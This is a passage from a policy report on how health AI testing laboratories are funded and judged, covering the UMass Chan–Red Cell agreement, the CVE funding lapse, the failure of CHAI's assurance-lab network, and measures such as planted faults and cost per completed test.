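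| Membership, with 20 members paying $47,500 a year | $10,000, plus the membership | Poor with a flat rate, better if it depends on sales | Large members can threaten to leave |
| Public money for half the fixed cost | $33,750 | Better | Less dependence on developers, more on politicians |
| Philanthropy of $193,000 a year | About $48,000 | Better while the gift lasts | Depends on the donors' interests |
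| A levy that pays the whole fixed cost | $10,000 | Good, if the levy depends on sales | Strong, because developers cannot withhold payment |

A laboratory that offers tests "at cost" may charge the full cost of a test, $57,500, or only the extra cost of running one more, $10,000. The lower price is reasonable when someone else has already paid the salaries, but if every customer pays it and nobody else contributes, the laboratory loses $950,000 a year.

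Even the full-cost fee is much harder on small companies. One test would cost a company with $1 million in annual sales 5.75% of its revenue, but a company with $100 million less than 0.06%. The laboratory could charge ten small customers half price, but the other ten would then have to pay $86,250 each, and some of those would go to a commercial tester.

Charging a margin instead of a fee at cost makes little difference to a laboratory's independence. At 10%, the margin brings in $115,000 a year, slightly more than the laboratory needs to replace equipment. A laboratory that charges exactly its costs has no savings, so losing one customer can force it to dismiss someone. That may put more pressure on its staff than a modest profit would.

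Membership makes income steadier because companies pay whether or not they have a product ready to test. If the rate depends on sales, five large companies might pay $110,000 each and 20 small ones $20,000 each. The small companies could then afford to join, but the five large ones would provide 58% of the membership income and would probably expect a say in what the laboratory tests.

A public subsidy that covers half of a laboratory's fixed costs lowers its fee as much as doubling the number of tests would, without rushing the staff. But the legislature has to renew the subsidy, and may be less willing to if the laboratory has embarrassed a local employer. Public money and philanthropy can both pay for tests that developers do not want. METR has raised large sums from donors to evaluate the most advanced AI models, but a laboratory that tests scheduling software for colonoscopies will find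 it harder to raise donations.

Of the six options, a levy best protects the laboratory's independence. A levy of 0.1% on developers with combined sales of $950 million would raise $950,000, enough to cover the whole fixed cost, and no developer could stop paying because of a bad report. But developers who never use the laboratory will object to paying for it, and a single state would struggle to collect the levy from companies elsewhere.

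For most small laboratories, combining fees with public money is probably the most practical choice. The $193,000 in the philanthropy row would cover the new data and the quarter of technical staff time spent on updates, so a funder with limited money could start with those costs.

### The Red Cell agreement

In 2025, UMass Chan found a regular source of customers in Red Cell Partners, a firm in McLean, Virginia, that starts and invests in technology companies. The two signed a memorandum of understanding in March and announced a two-year agreement in June. According to UMass Chan, Red Cell was founded in 2020 and has built more than a dozen companies in health care, cybersecurity and national security, and its portfolio has raised over $400 million.

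Under the agreement, Red Cell selects health AI products from its portfolio and UMass Chan evaluates them "at cost" (UMass Chan, 2025). The medical school provides data access through its research informatics core and receives fees for its services. The evaluations are meant to be quick and to use real clinical data. UMass Chan also joined Partners Advancing Critical Technologies, a Red Cell programme intended to get new technology into use faster.

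Adrian Zai, one of the laboratory's leaders, said the partnership would create "a feeder system of AI companies to come to us" and help the laboratory build its business model. It would also help determine how quickly the laboratory had to finish a test for start-ups to stay competitive. This information is useful to a new laboratory, which cannot set a fee without knowing how long a test takes.

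The agreement can bring the laboratory a series of products to test through one negotiation, so it spends less time looking for customers and can plan its staff's work. A young company in the portfolio gets access to hospital data that it would struggle to get alone, and at-cost pricing may make the test affordable. The laboratory also gains experience testing products that companies are preparing to sell.

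But Red Cell has a financial interest in the results, because an investor gains when its companies' products pass. Red Cell also chooses which products to send, so it could hold back the weak ones.

The two partners also describe the work differently. In its summary of the agreement, UMass Chan says it will "test, evaluate and certify" products. Red Cell Partners describes a framework to "evaluate, certify, and develop" them, with access to data to "refine AI solutions for healthcare". Developing and certifying the same product would combine advice with testing. Access to the data raises another problem, because a product refined on records from the same hospitals that supply the test may perform better in Worcester than elsewhere.

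UMass Chan calls Red Cell an incubator, but the laboratory's ban on companies linked to incubators applies only to UMass incubators. Neither partner has announced that UMass Chan holds shares in Red Cell's companies, but the laboratory could still come to depend on Red Cell's fees.

The partners have not published the fee, the number of products or Red Cell's share of the laboratory's income, so it is unknown how much the laboratory depends on Red Cell. They also have not said whether "at cost" means the full cost of a test or only the extra cost. If Red Cell sent eight of the 20 products in the hypothetical laboratory and paid the full cost, it would provide 40% of the fees, and losing it would leave the laboratory $380,000 short. If Red Cell paid only the extra cost, losing it would not harm the laboratory financially, but some other source would be paying the salaries of staff who run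 tests for a private investor.

None of this shows that Red Cell has influenced a result. Zai said the shared goal was to identify which tools were safe and effective "and which are not", and the laboratory may well have failed some of Red Cell's products, but outsiders can't tell without published results. The agreement should end in the first half of 2027, and renewal would be a good time to publish Red Cell's share of the fees, the number of products it sent and how many of them passed.

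### What happened when CVE had one payer

Public funding can also end suddenly, even for a service that much of the world uses. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly known software flaw its own number, so that a hospital, a software maker and a security company know they are discussing the same flaw. MITRE runs the programme under a contract with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a US federal agency. In April 2025, 453 organisations could assign the numbers, but the central service depended on that one contract.

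On 15 April 2025, a letter became public in which Yosry Barsoum, a MITRE vice president, warned that the funding was about to expire. The government appeared to have no plan to renew it, and the $57.8 million contract ran out the next day. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE for 11 months* reported that if the funding had lapsed, MITRE would have added no new flaws to the CVE list and the website would eventually have shut down. Copies of the old records would have stayed available elsewhere.

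That evening, CISA used an option in the contract to extend it for 11 months, to 16 March 2026. It confirmed the extension on the morning of 16 April, so the service never stopped.

The two organisations gave different explanations. Barsoum said CISA had "identified incremental funding" to keep the work going. Hartman replied for CISA in *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program* that there had been no funding problem, only "a contract administration issue" that the agency had resolved in time. The distinction matters less to people who rely on a service than to the agency, because a contract signed late can stop the work just as a budget cut can.

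Members of the programme's board announced a non-profit CVE Foundation during the scare. They had spent a year planning to move the programme there, partly because they worried about relying on a single government. That September, CISA said the programme needed continuing public investment but that it was considering other sources of funding too, and MeriTalk reported that CISA planned to seek money from other governments. CISA opposed private control, arguing in a separate statement that private bodies would have conflicts of interest and put shareholder value before national security. That is a fair objection to a company. A non-profit foundation has no shareholders, but it could still have a conflict of interest if it had to raise money from the software makers whose flaws it lists.

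The 11-month extension did not lead to a second crisis. In January 2026 the board learned there would be "no funding cliff in March". CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reported that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract. According to its sources, CVE had moved to a protected line in CISA's budget, after years of competing with other projects for leftover funds. The contract's price and end date are not public. MITRE refused a board member's repeated requests to see it, citing legal protections.

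This arrangement is safer than the old one, but it still has a single payer. CISA remained the only federal sponsor in August 2026, according to *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026). In June, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) had described a proposal to give the programme a basis in law, but the proposal did not reach a vote in the House. CISA officials had warned that rigid rules could stop the programme from adapting. In September the agency promised to sustain it "into the foreseeable future", according to *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026).

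The programme's workload has grown, partly because AI is helping researchers find flaws faster. It had published more than 67,000 new entries by mid-September 2026, and *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) cites a forecast of 96,000 for the whole year. A fixed payment would buy less work on each entry as the number rises. An AI testing laboratory faces the same problem if developers release new versions more often.

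A state laboratory with a dozen customers would be unlikely to be rescued as CVE was. Security companies and governments around the world protested within hours, and CVE's contract already contained an option that CISA could use overnight. A laboratory's funder should agree to give at least six months' notice before ending support, and the laboratory should try to save enough to finish the tests it has started. Six months of fixed costs in the hypothetical budget is $475,000, which few new laboratories could save quickly, so the notice period is the more realistic protection.

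### Signs of trouble

A funder that asks for the right figures can spot many problems before the money runs out. MassTech could collect these figures by adding a few lines to the report it already requires every six months.

Idle equipment is the easiest sign to measure. The laboratory can report how many hours outside customers used its servers and rooms, and count use by the university's own researchers and students separately. Otherwise, a simulation centre could look busy even if no company had brought in a product for months. Low use in the first year may only mean that contracts are taking time. If it continues into a third year, the funder should ask whether the fee is too high or whether anyone ever wanted the service.

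The funder should also know how much of the laboratory's income comes from its largest customer, counting companies with the same investor as one. No set limit exists for this share, but the funder can compare the possible loss with the laboratory's savings. In the example with 20 tests, each lost test leaves $47,500 of fixed costs unpaid. A laboratory with $190,000 in savings could lose four tests and still get through the year, but a customer that buys eight would have an uncomfortable amount of power over it.

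Out-of-date tests are harder to notice because the laboratory can keep selling them. Cancelling the $60,000 for new data in the hypothetical budget would lower the fee by $3,000 at 20 tests a year, and customers might not object. The funder can ask when staff last changed each test and what share of the patient records comes from the past two years. A rising pass rate is also worth checking, because it may mean that products have improved or that developers have learned what is in the test. The laboratory can tell which by testing some recent products on new records that no developer has seen. If they score much lower than they did on the old test, the old test needs replacing.

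## Why the planned network of health AI laboratories was dropped

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) planned about 30 laboratories like the one in Worcester before it knew who would pay for their tests. CHAI is a non-profit whose members include hospitals, universities and technology companies. In March 2024 its chief executive, Brian Anderson, said he expected the laboratories to be running that year, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs*. CHAI gave up the plan less than a year later, about nine months before senior federal officials publicly attacked the organization in October 2025.

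### How the laboratories would have worked

Anderson, a former family doctor, organised groups of companies and hospitals for MITRE during the Covid-19 pandemic and helped found CHAI in 2021. He hoped MITRE would run it. MITRE declined because the role might conflict with its duty to represent the government's interests, according to *The government can’t ensure artificial intelligence is safe* (2025), a Politico article. CHAI became a separate non-profit in March 2024 with Anderson in charge. By the end of the year it had nearly 3,000 members, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. Annual fees ranged from $5,000 for small companies to $250,000 for larger ones.

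Shah, Halamka and Saria, all members of CHAI's board, had proposed the network in a medical journal in December 2023. Each laboratory would hold patient records from its own part of the country. A company that wanted to sell software to hospitals with mostly urban Black patients, for example, could send it to a laboratory with records from similar patients.

The laboratories were to measure a product's accuracy, compare its results across groups of patients, simulate its use in a hospital and see whether clinicians could work with it. They would also keep checking it after installation. But according to CHAI's *Building Trust in Health AI*, certification would begin with laboratories that tested products before installation. Hospitals later proved more interested in the checks after installation.

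John Halamka, who chaired CHAI's board and ran the Mayo Clinic's technology platform, expected major universities to host the laboratories. By the end of 2024, the seven candidates for certification were Halamka's platform, UMass Memorial Medical Center and five start-ups.

CHAI and the ANSI National Accreditation Board, an American body that accredits laboratories, drafted the certification rules using ISO 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. According to CHAI (2024), a laboratory would have to disclose its conflicts of interest and protect developers' intellectual property, and its data would have to meet requirements based on draft federal guidance. The *CHAI Assurance Service Provider Certification Handbook* (Hill, 2025) set out the final rules, which also required an outside audit of the laboratory's security.

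A developer would receive a report card on its product's performance and could show it to hospitals. CHAI also designed a "model card", similar to a nutrition label, on which developers describe their product's purpose, data and known risks. In March 2024 Anderson promised to publish the report cards "in a registry for everyone to see".

The final rules were much more favorable to developers. The customer, usually the developer, specified the data for the test and decided whether to publish the result. The laboratory could not falsify or selectively report data, but a developer could still ask for testing on records that suited its product and keep a bad result private.

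#### Who would pay

About 80 people from CHAI's member organisations were still debating this question at a meeting in Las Vegas in October 2024, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI members hash out remaining questions about AI assurance labs*. They agreed that a developer would pay for a test before seeking approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, but many health AI products never need that approval.

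A doctor at the meeting thought a hospital that wanted a product tested before buying it should pay for the test, since hospitals already pay for their own trials. Others said a developer who paid might expect approval in return, and would add the cost to the product's price anyway. It was also unclear whether Duke, Mayo and Stanford, which build many AI tools for their own patients, would send those tools to a laboratory.

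Anderson expected each evaluation to cost thousands of dollars rather than millions, according to Faces of Digital Health's *How will health AI assurance labs look like* (2024), and hoped that competition between laboratories would keep prices down. The hypothetical laboratory in the previous section needed $57,500 per test if it ran 20 tests a year. Competition could have raised that figure by dividing a small number of customers among 30 laboratories, each with its own salaries to pay.

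### The dispute in Washington

The Biden administration liked the plan because the FDA was short of staff. The FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, said the agency could not monitor all advanced AI tools without doubling its workforce. Micky Tripathi, who coordinated health technology for the Department of Health and Human Services, and Troy Tazbaz, who led the FDA's digital health centre, joined CHAI's board as non-voting members.

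Start-ups and their investors objected almost immediately. Julie Yoo, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, told Reader (2024) that several organisations chosen to review products ran their own AI incubators, so they could end up judging competitors of the companies they supported. Anderson replied that smaller firms should join CHAI if they wanted a say, and that CHAI would be a failure if only universities and big technology companies led it.

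Yoo's objection was hard to answer because few organisations have both the patient records and the experts to test medical AI, and those that do often develop it too. Kev Coleman, of the Paragon Health Institute, a think tank with close ties to Donald Trump, made the same point. Coleman wanted the FDA to play the main role and to get the trained staff it needed.

#### Republican objections in 2024

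At a House hearing in May 2024, the Republican Mariannette Miller-Meeks said the arrangement did not "pass the smell test" and asked whether the FDA would outsource certification to CHAI. Jeff Shuren, then the FDA's head of medical devices, said the agency might consider anything useful CHAI produced, but "they don't work for us, we don't work for them", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates*.

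In June, Miller-Meeks and three other House Republicans wrote to Shuren. They supported using outside experts in regulation, but said that the large technology companies and hospital systems in CHAI had a clear conflict of interest because they all had AI incubators.

Tripathi and Tazbaz left the board in early July. Tripathi told Fierce Healthcare that he had resigned after becoming the health department's chief AI officer, and the FDA said it no longer needed to be involved at that level. According to Politico, both wanted to avoid "collisions" between CHAI members' interests and government policy.

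The public still associated CHAI with the government after they left, partly because officials kept promoting assurance laboratories. In September the department's deputy secretary, Andrea Palm, announced that the administration would launch a national network of them. Anderson said at the time that he had no idea what the announcement meant.

After the November election, the four Republicans wrote to Tripathi as well. They were "particularly troubled by the possible creation of fee-based assurance labs" made up of competing companies, Fox reports in *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs*. They feared that a start-up might have to pay a rival to examine its product before selling it to hospitals.

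Anderson said CHAI might go further than disclosure and forbid a laboratory from evaluating any model it could profit from. The final rules did not include this ban. They prohibited payments tied to a model's results and required a firewall in organisations that both supplied data and sold AI, but they allowed many other conflicts of interest if the laboratory disclosed them. A first violation brought only a written warning.

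#### The October 2025 attack

Jim O'Neill, the Trump administration's deputy health secretary, told Politico in October 2025 that CHAI "don't speak for us" and could become a cartel. O'Neill and Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner, then published *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again* in the Washington Examiner. They compared CHAI's role to putting Boeing in charge of airline safety, and said the Biden administration had given CHAI "the power to regulate and stifle health-tech startups". They wrote that "we will not force taxpayers to fund assurance labs" or any other regulatory model that the government could not hold accountable.

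CHAI never had regulatory authority, a point O'Neill himself stressed, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*. But start-ups had some reason to think its voluntary tests might become compulsory. Days before Trump took office in January 2025, the health department published a plan in which it said it might consider new rules to encourage public-private testing of AI. The plan cited the article in which CHAI's leaders had proposed the laboratories.

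Anderson answered that CHAI had "nothing to do with government regulation" and would adapt to whatever policy the government chose. Its work was voluntary, and about 700 of its 3,000 members were start-ups, which joined to learn what hospitals wanted to buy. Each company had only one seat in a working group, so start-ups outnumbered the large technology companies. Companies did not have to reveal their intellectual property in model cards.

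These are good answers to the charge that CHAI was a regulator or a club for large companies. They are less convincing about who controlled it, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as founding partners, had guaranteed seats on a board that advised CHAI's directors.

The government's criticism surprised Anderson. He said the administration had requested its meetings with CHAI, and he had attended the White House launch of its AI plan in July. By 10 October, Amazon had not renewed its membership and Microsoft was reviewing its own, according to STAT's *HHS wants to weaken AI coalition pushing for more regulation* (2025). Neither company linked its decision to the criticism. Microsoft later left too. Anderson said no hospitals or other care providers had left, and named four that had joined since, including Emory and the University of Texas.

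### Why CHAI gave up the laboratories

Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that the plan collapsed near the start of Trump's second term, in January 2025, after a series of conversations rather than one decision. The best-supported explanation is that too few people wanted to pay for the kind of test CHAI planned. Hospitals were more worried about AI they had already installed.

#### Few customers

CHAI's leaders had assumed that doctors and nurses would be most interested in tests done before a hospital bought a product, but Anderson said they turned out to want monitoring after installation. Other evidence supports his account, which matters because a chief executive has a reason to present a failed project as a response to members' wishes.

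BeeKeeperAI provides a secure platform for testing AI on patient records. In May 2025 the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) certified it to test heart failure software with two medical schools, Mount Sinai in New York and Morehouse in Atlanta. At the launch, the partners had no models in testing or lined up, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms*.

Michael Blum, BeeKeeperAI's chief executive, said many start-ups' products were less ready than the companies claimed. He said another test "could create waves" for companies that had begun selling. A developer with paying customers could lose them if the test went badly, and would gain much less from a good result if hospitals were already buying its product without one.

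Some developers also worried that their secrets could leak if a laboratory belonged to a competing institution. CHAI's rules on intellectual property addressed this, but a start-up could avoid the risk entirely by not using the laboratories.

#### Hospitals' need for local tests

Califf said in October 2024 that hospitals needed to validate AI "in the situation in which it's being used", and that he knew of no American health system able to do this properly (Axios, *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works*, 2024).

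CHAI knew this and presented the laboratories as an addition to local testing. But a hospital that still had to run its own test would get less value from an outside test. BeeKeeperAI's partnership could test a model on a broad set of patients, but not locally for a particular hospital.

Small hospitals had the most to gain from outside tests because they could not afford their own. Sanford Health, which runs 48 medical centres, already had a team to check new products. A manager there told Axios that the work took enormous resources and was hardly sustainable for smaller systems. Hospitals that could pay for laboratory tests had already hired their own analysts, so the likeliest buyers were those with the least money.

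#### Price

The evidence that price stopped developers from using the laboratories is weak. CHAI's members worried that certification would make AI products more expensive, but there was little testing to charge for. Blum gave no prices because they would depend on the data, the time and the complexity of the model, but he said a simple test lasting a week or two was "not particularly expensive".

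The cost of oversight also mattered. Early in 2025, one of the country's best-resourced hospitals told Anderson that it was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of AI models and could not afford to do the same for many more. Even free laboratory tests would have done little to reduce this cost, because the hospital would still have had to monitor each model in use.

#### The loss of federal goodwill

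The Republican letters and the election may have contributed to the end of the plan. Developers who expected new federal rules had a reason to get their AI tested, and Trump's win weakened that reason. O'Neill and Makary's article came too late to have ended the plan.

Equality AI, a start-up that worked on checking health AI, shut down in January 2025, which gives this explanation some support. Its chief executive, Maia Hightower, blamed Trump's cancellation of President Biden's order on AI, which she said had made it impossible to raise money. But *Health AI startup shuts down after failed pivot to LLMs* (Aguilar, 2025) also cites an unsuccessful change of business, and Hightower called the cancellation only the final nail in the coffin. Anderson said during those months that he was hopeful about working with the new administration. Lost goodwill probably damaged CHAI more than it damaged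 the laboratories.

#### Poor organisation

CHAI kept missing its own deadlines. It expected about 30 laboratories in 2024, reduced this to two by December, and then aimed to certify the first early in 2025. It also set deadlines before its members had agreed on basics such as who the customers were.

CHAI communicated its change of direction poorly. It did not announce the change until about June 2025, when Anderson described it as a matter of "naming conventions". On 3 June he told members at Stanford that "the assurance labs are not dead", but he now calls the concept a misstep. Roughly 32 organisations had offered to run laboratories, and it is unclear whether CHAI ever told them about the change. Anderson says many of them became CHAI's partners in other work, but three of those partners told Fierce Healthcare that they had joined or begun formal relations with CHAI only in 2025.

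An anonymous executive who had worked closely with CHAI said it had rushed to define products before its members agreed on a purpose. Others were more forgiving. Mara Lederman, whose company Signal1 is a CHAI partner, suggested thinking of CHAI as a start-up, which would naturally change its plans often. Better management would have saved members time and confusion, but it would not have brought in customers for the tests.

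### What CHAI certified and what it does now

CHAI never certified a network of laboratories like the one Anderson had described. BeeKeeperAI's partnership came closest, but Fierce Healthcare's later investigation does not mention any model that the partnership tested. Becker's Hospital Review counted two certified laboratories in October 2025. The second, Citadel AI, sells software for testing and monitoring AI, according to CHAI's *Citadel AI*.

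CHAI had by then replaced "laboratory" with the broader term "assurance resource provider". By January 2026 CHAI's *Assurance Resource Providers* listed 11 certified or upcoming firms. Most offered software or advice for managing AI inside a hospital, which is useful but does not give a buyer an independent evaluation of a product. In February 2026 CHAI told the firms to stop calling themselves certified. They now belong to a "Partner Program", which Anderson said reflected members' demand for a wider range of tools.

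CHAI still brings hospitals and companies together to write guidance. In May 2026 it published playbooks for managing AI, the work of more than 150 people from over 100 healthcare organisations (Pennic, 2026, *Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) Launches In-Depth Governance Playbooks*). In 2025 it had agreed to develop a certification programme with the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. The Joint Commission launched an AI certification in June 2026, for healthcare organisations rather than AI products.

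Another CHAI project, begun in July 2026, helps public health agencies try out generative AI for tasks such as translation and predicting waves of drug use. OpenAI and Anthropic donated licences for up to 2,000 users, according to PYMNTS's *Coalition Launches National Initiative to Test and Scale Health AI* (2026). CHAI is helping agencies adopt products from companies whose work an independent laboratory might have had to criticise.

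Hughes (2026) reported in *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* that in December 2026 Anderson still argued that the main obstacle for health AI was a lack of proof that the tools work. Several states are building sandboxes, which are controlled settings for trying out such tools. The American Heart Association is also developing a laboratory with the company Dandelion Health, limited to AI that predicts heart disease and related conditions. The laboratory's narrow scope should make it easier to find the right data and experts, though it will still need customers.

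### What a public funder can learn

CHAI had about 32 organisations interested in running laboratories, but its first certified partnership opened with no products to test. A funder can easily make the same mistake of treating operators' interest as demand for testing, because grant applications come from would-be operators rather than future customers. Before choosing an operator, the funder should look for signed orders from developers or hospitals. If hospitals mostly want help with software they already use, it should pay for monitoring instead of a laboratory.

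CHAI's large membership also did not convince its critics that it was legitimate. Adding start-ups helped, but critics mainly worried that a company might have to show its product to a competitor. CHAI was still drafting its conflict rules when members of Congress began asking about them. A funder should settle who may test whose products before it announces a laboratory.

Federal endorsement made CHAI look official, so it attracted the suspicion that regulators face, but it had no regulatory power to make anyone use its laboratories. The next administration could withdraw the endorsement simply by announcing it in a newspaper article. A government that wants hospitals to rely on independent tests can require those tests by law, perhaps starting with public hospitals' purchases of high-risk products. If it is not ready to do that, its officials should stay off the operator's board and say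 clearly that testing is voluntary.

A state-funded laboratory has some advantages over CHAI's network. The laboratory at UMass Chan was separate from the network, although Anderson attended its launch. A state agency approved its grant under a state law, so O'Neill and Makary's refusal to spend federal money does not affect it. The state can also set conditions and demand reports, which partly addresses their complaint about paying for testing that the government cannot hold accountable.

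A state grant does not bring customers unless the state also requires or buys tests. It can also look like official approval of every product the laboratory tests, so the grant agreement should forbid companies from advertising the grant as approval.

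## Judging whether the money worked

A state that pays for an AI testing laboratory usually hopes to help its economy and make AI safer. A test result can improve safety but hurt the economy. Suppose a company with 12 employees submits a triage tool for testing, and the laboratory finds that it sends some heart attack patients home. The company withdraws the tool and lays off four people. An official who counts only jobs would record a loss, even though patients are safer.

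MassTech chose projects mainly for their economic benefits, so its routine reports are unlikely to show whether the Worcester laboratory made any product safer. A funder who wants to know this has to ask for different figures from the start.

### Eight measures

Jobs, new firms and money attracted are evidence about a testing facility's effect on the economy. Its effect on safety can be judged by whether testers found faults, whether developers changed or withdrew products, whether others could reproduce the tests and whether anyone else adopted the methods.

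| Measure | Evidence about | Data needed | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added jobs and new firms among users | Economy | Staff numbers before and after, for users and for similar firms elsewhere | Counting jobs that were never at risk |
| Investment in users after a test | Economy | Date and size of each deal, and when talks began | Including deals that investors had already agreed |
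| Serious faults found per test | Safety | A log of faults, graded on a scale fixed in advance | Splitting one fault into five, or calling small faults serious |
| Share of serious faults fixed, or products withdrawn, within six months | Safety | A retest of the next version, or proof of withdrawal | Taking the developer's word for it |
| Share of planted faults found | Safety | Products that an outsider has secretly altered | Planting obvious faults, or warning the testers |
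| Agreement with a second laboratory | Safety | The stored product and both sets of raw results | Repeating only the easy tests, or comparing notes |
| Methods in use elsewhere | Safety | Names of organisations that have run the method, with dates | Counting downloads, or partners paid to take part |
| Cost per completed test | Value for money | Full accounts, and the number and type of tests | Favouring quick tests, or leaving out donated staff and rooms |

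The job figures need a comparison group. Suppose ten firms that used a laboratory employed 200 people before it opened and 230 two years later. If similar firms elsewhere grew by 10% over the same period, the users would probably have reached 220 anyway, so the laboratory added about ten jobs, not 30. A $555,000 grant would then have cost $55,500 per job, not $18,500. Even ten may be an overestimate, because ambitious firms are more likely both to grow and to get their products tested.

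Eight measures are probably enough for a small laboratory. According to Gallo, critics of the US Department of Energy's oversight of its research centres complain that hundreds of officials double-check routine decisions, which adds delay and cost. Since 2002 the department has relied more on the centres' own monitoring systems. In 2013 the National Academy of Public Administration warned it to verify that these systems could catch problems early. A state could likewise let a laboratory log its own faults, and the state could then check a sample of the entries.

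### Why a high pass rate is ambiguous

A laboratory's pass rate does not show how many dangerous products it missed. Suppose two laboratories each test 100 products and pass 91 of them. At the first, ten products had a serious fault and the testers caught nine, so one dangerous product passed. At the second, 30 had a serious fault and the testers also caught nine, so 21 passed.

If testers never fail a sound product, the failure rate is:

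Failure rate = share of products with a serious fault × share of those faults that testers catch

A funder cannot work out either of the other two numbers from the failure rate alone, but can find one of them by planting faults. With the developer's consent, the funder hires someone outside the laboratory to alter a copy of a real product, for example by making heart software less accurate on recordings from older machines. The funder then submits the copy to the laboratory under an invented company name.

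If the second laboratory finds six of 20 planted faults, its catch rate is 30%. Its 9% failure rate then implies that about 30% of the products it tested had a serious fault (0.09 ÷ 0.30). This estimate is rough, because with 20 planted faults the true catch rate could plausibly be from 12% to 54%. That range is still narrow enough to distinguish this laboratory from one that finds 18 of the 20.

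The funder should also submit some unaltered copies, because a tester who reported a fault in every product would catch all the planted ones. The main drawback is cost, since each altered product needs a full test. Putting several faults in one product is cheaper, but finding one may prompt the testers to look harder for the rest. Planted faults also show only whether testers can find the kinds of fault somebody thought to plant.

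Testing by a second laboratory can reveal faults the first one missed and help estimate how many both missed. Suppose laboratory A finds 12 faults in a product and laboratory B, working separately, finds ten, of which eight are the same. B found two-thirds of A's faults, so its ten are probably about two-thirds of the total, which makes the total about 15. Together the laboratories found 14, so they probably missed one. If only four faults had matched, the estimated total would be 30, with 12 still undiscovered. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. For AI, the estimate will often be too low, because testers with similar training tend to miss the same subtle faults.

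### Cost per completed test

A capital grant pays for equipment that lasts several years, so each year's tests should bear only part of its cost:

Cost per completed test = (cost of assets ÷ years of useful life + yearly running costs) ÷ tests completed in the year

Suppose a laboratory spends $555,000 on equipment that lasts five years. Its running costs are $1.15 million for 20 tests, as in the hypothetical budget used earlier to set a fee. Each test then costs:

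($555,000 ÷ 5 + $1,150,000) ÷ 20 = $63,050

An official who ignored the equipment would calculate a cost of $57,500 per test, and one who charged the whole grant to the first year would calculate $85,250. If the equipment lasted only three years, each test would cost $66,750. Unfinished tests make a larger difference than a shorter equipment life. If five of the 20 developers pulled out after staff had done most of the work, the 15 completed tests would cost about $84,000 each.

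The funder can compare the cost per completed test with a commercial tester's price for the same job. The tests have to be similar, because a laboratory can halve its average cost by replacing studies of heart software with short chatbot questionnaires. The cost per serious fault fixed is closer to what the public wants. If the 20 completed tests led developers to fix eight serious faults, each fix cost about $158,000. But the cost per fix rises as products improve and have fewer faults to find, so it makes a poor target.

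### What would have happened without the grant

Additionality is hard to judge when a state has only one laboratory, because there is no similar state or laboratory to compare it with. But the laboratory has many potential users, and a funder can compare them with one another or with their own past.

The simplest method is to survey developers and hospitals before the laboratory opens, to establish a baseline. The funder asks developers how many of their products an outsider has tested and what they paid for the testing, and asks hospitals how many serious faults they have reported. In Worcester, about 18 months passed between the vote and the first tests, which is long enough for such a survey. A baseline is weak evidence by itself because AI products change quickly. Reported faults may also rise after a laboratory opens simply because people are looking for them.

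Rejected applicants are a better comparison if the programme turned them down for reasons unrelated to the quality of their products. The AI Airlock, a British programme in which companies test medical AI with advice from the medicines and devices regulator (MHRA), took five of the 40 applicants for its pilot. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) says the selection favoured companies that were ready to start and already had data, so these five would probably have done better than the other 35 without any help. A fairer comparison would use the applicants who narrowly missed a place.

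The pilot's participants also said they would have expected to do the same testing eventually, and that the programme brought it forward. The benefit of such a programme is mostly that testing happens sooner. If a company would have found a fault nine months later without the programme, in a product used on 2,000 patients a month, the programme protected up to 18,000 patients rather than everyone who would ever use the product.

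The strongest method is a staged roll-out. Suppose 40 companies, each with one product, qualify for a laboratory that can test 20 products a year. The laboratory picks 20 products by lot to test in the first year and leaves the other 20 for the second. At the start of the second year, it runs the same test on the current versions of all 40, using new patient records. If half of the products that waited have a serious fault but only 10% of the earlier group do, the first round of testing probably caused the difference.

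Drawing lots costs almost nothing, and the waiting companies would have had to wait anyway. But a sample this small can detect only large effects. To reliably detect a fall from 50% to 30%, the laboratory would need about 90 products in each group. Someone outside the laboratory should mark the second-year tests without knowing which group each product belongs to, because the laboratory would benefit from a favourable comparison.

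### What auditors found at federal research centres

The Defense Department committed about $2.6 billion in the 2021 financial year to its ten federally funded research and development centres, including the largest one run by MITRE. The Government Accountability Office's *Federal Research Centers* (2022) examined how the department judged their work. Each centre's sponsor, usually a military office, measured its performance at least once a year. But the central research office that oversees all ten was guaranteed access to those results only in reviews that could be five years apart.

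The central office did have a right to yearly figures on money and staff. It asked the sponsors to break these down by project, which could have helped it find duplicated work, but some sent less detailed figures in the old format. The department agreed to require yearly performance information, but in June 2025 it was still reviewing the new instruction, and GAO lists the recommendation as open. A state can avoid this problem by naming in the grant agreement everyone who must receive the laboratory's results.

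It was harder to measure whether the centres' work did any good. The sponsors of six centres told GAO that they struggled with this because research may take years to have an effect, and the effect may be hard to quantify. They relied on substitutes such as customer satisfaction and technology transfer to other organisations. The sponsor of RAND's Army centre was developing a better measure and planned to check after each project whether the work had led to a practical course of action and helped senior leaders make a decision. A health laboratory could similarly ask hospitals whether a test report had changed what they bought.

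The sponsors also had to consider whether anyone else could do the centres' work. The Navy's sponsor hired a contractor, who narrowed 1,645 possible alternatives to its analysis centre down to 21. Each of the 21 had the skills for part of the work, but none could do all of it, so the sponsor concluded that only the existing centre was suitable. An incumbent will nearly always win if rivals must be able to do everything it does, so a state should ask about each kind of test separately.

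#### Incomplete surveys at Homeland Security

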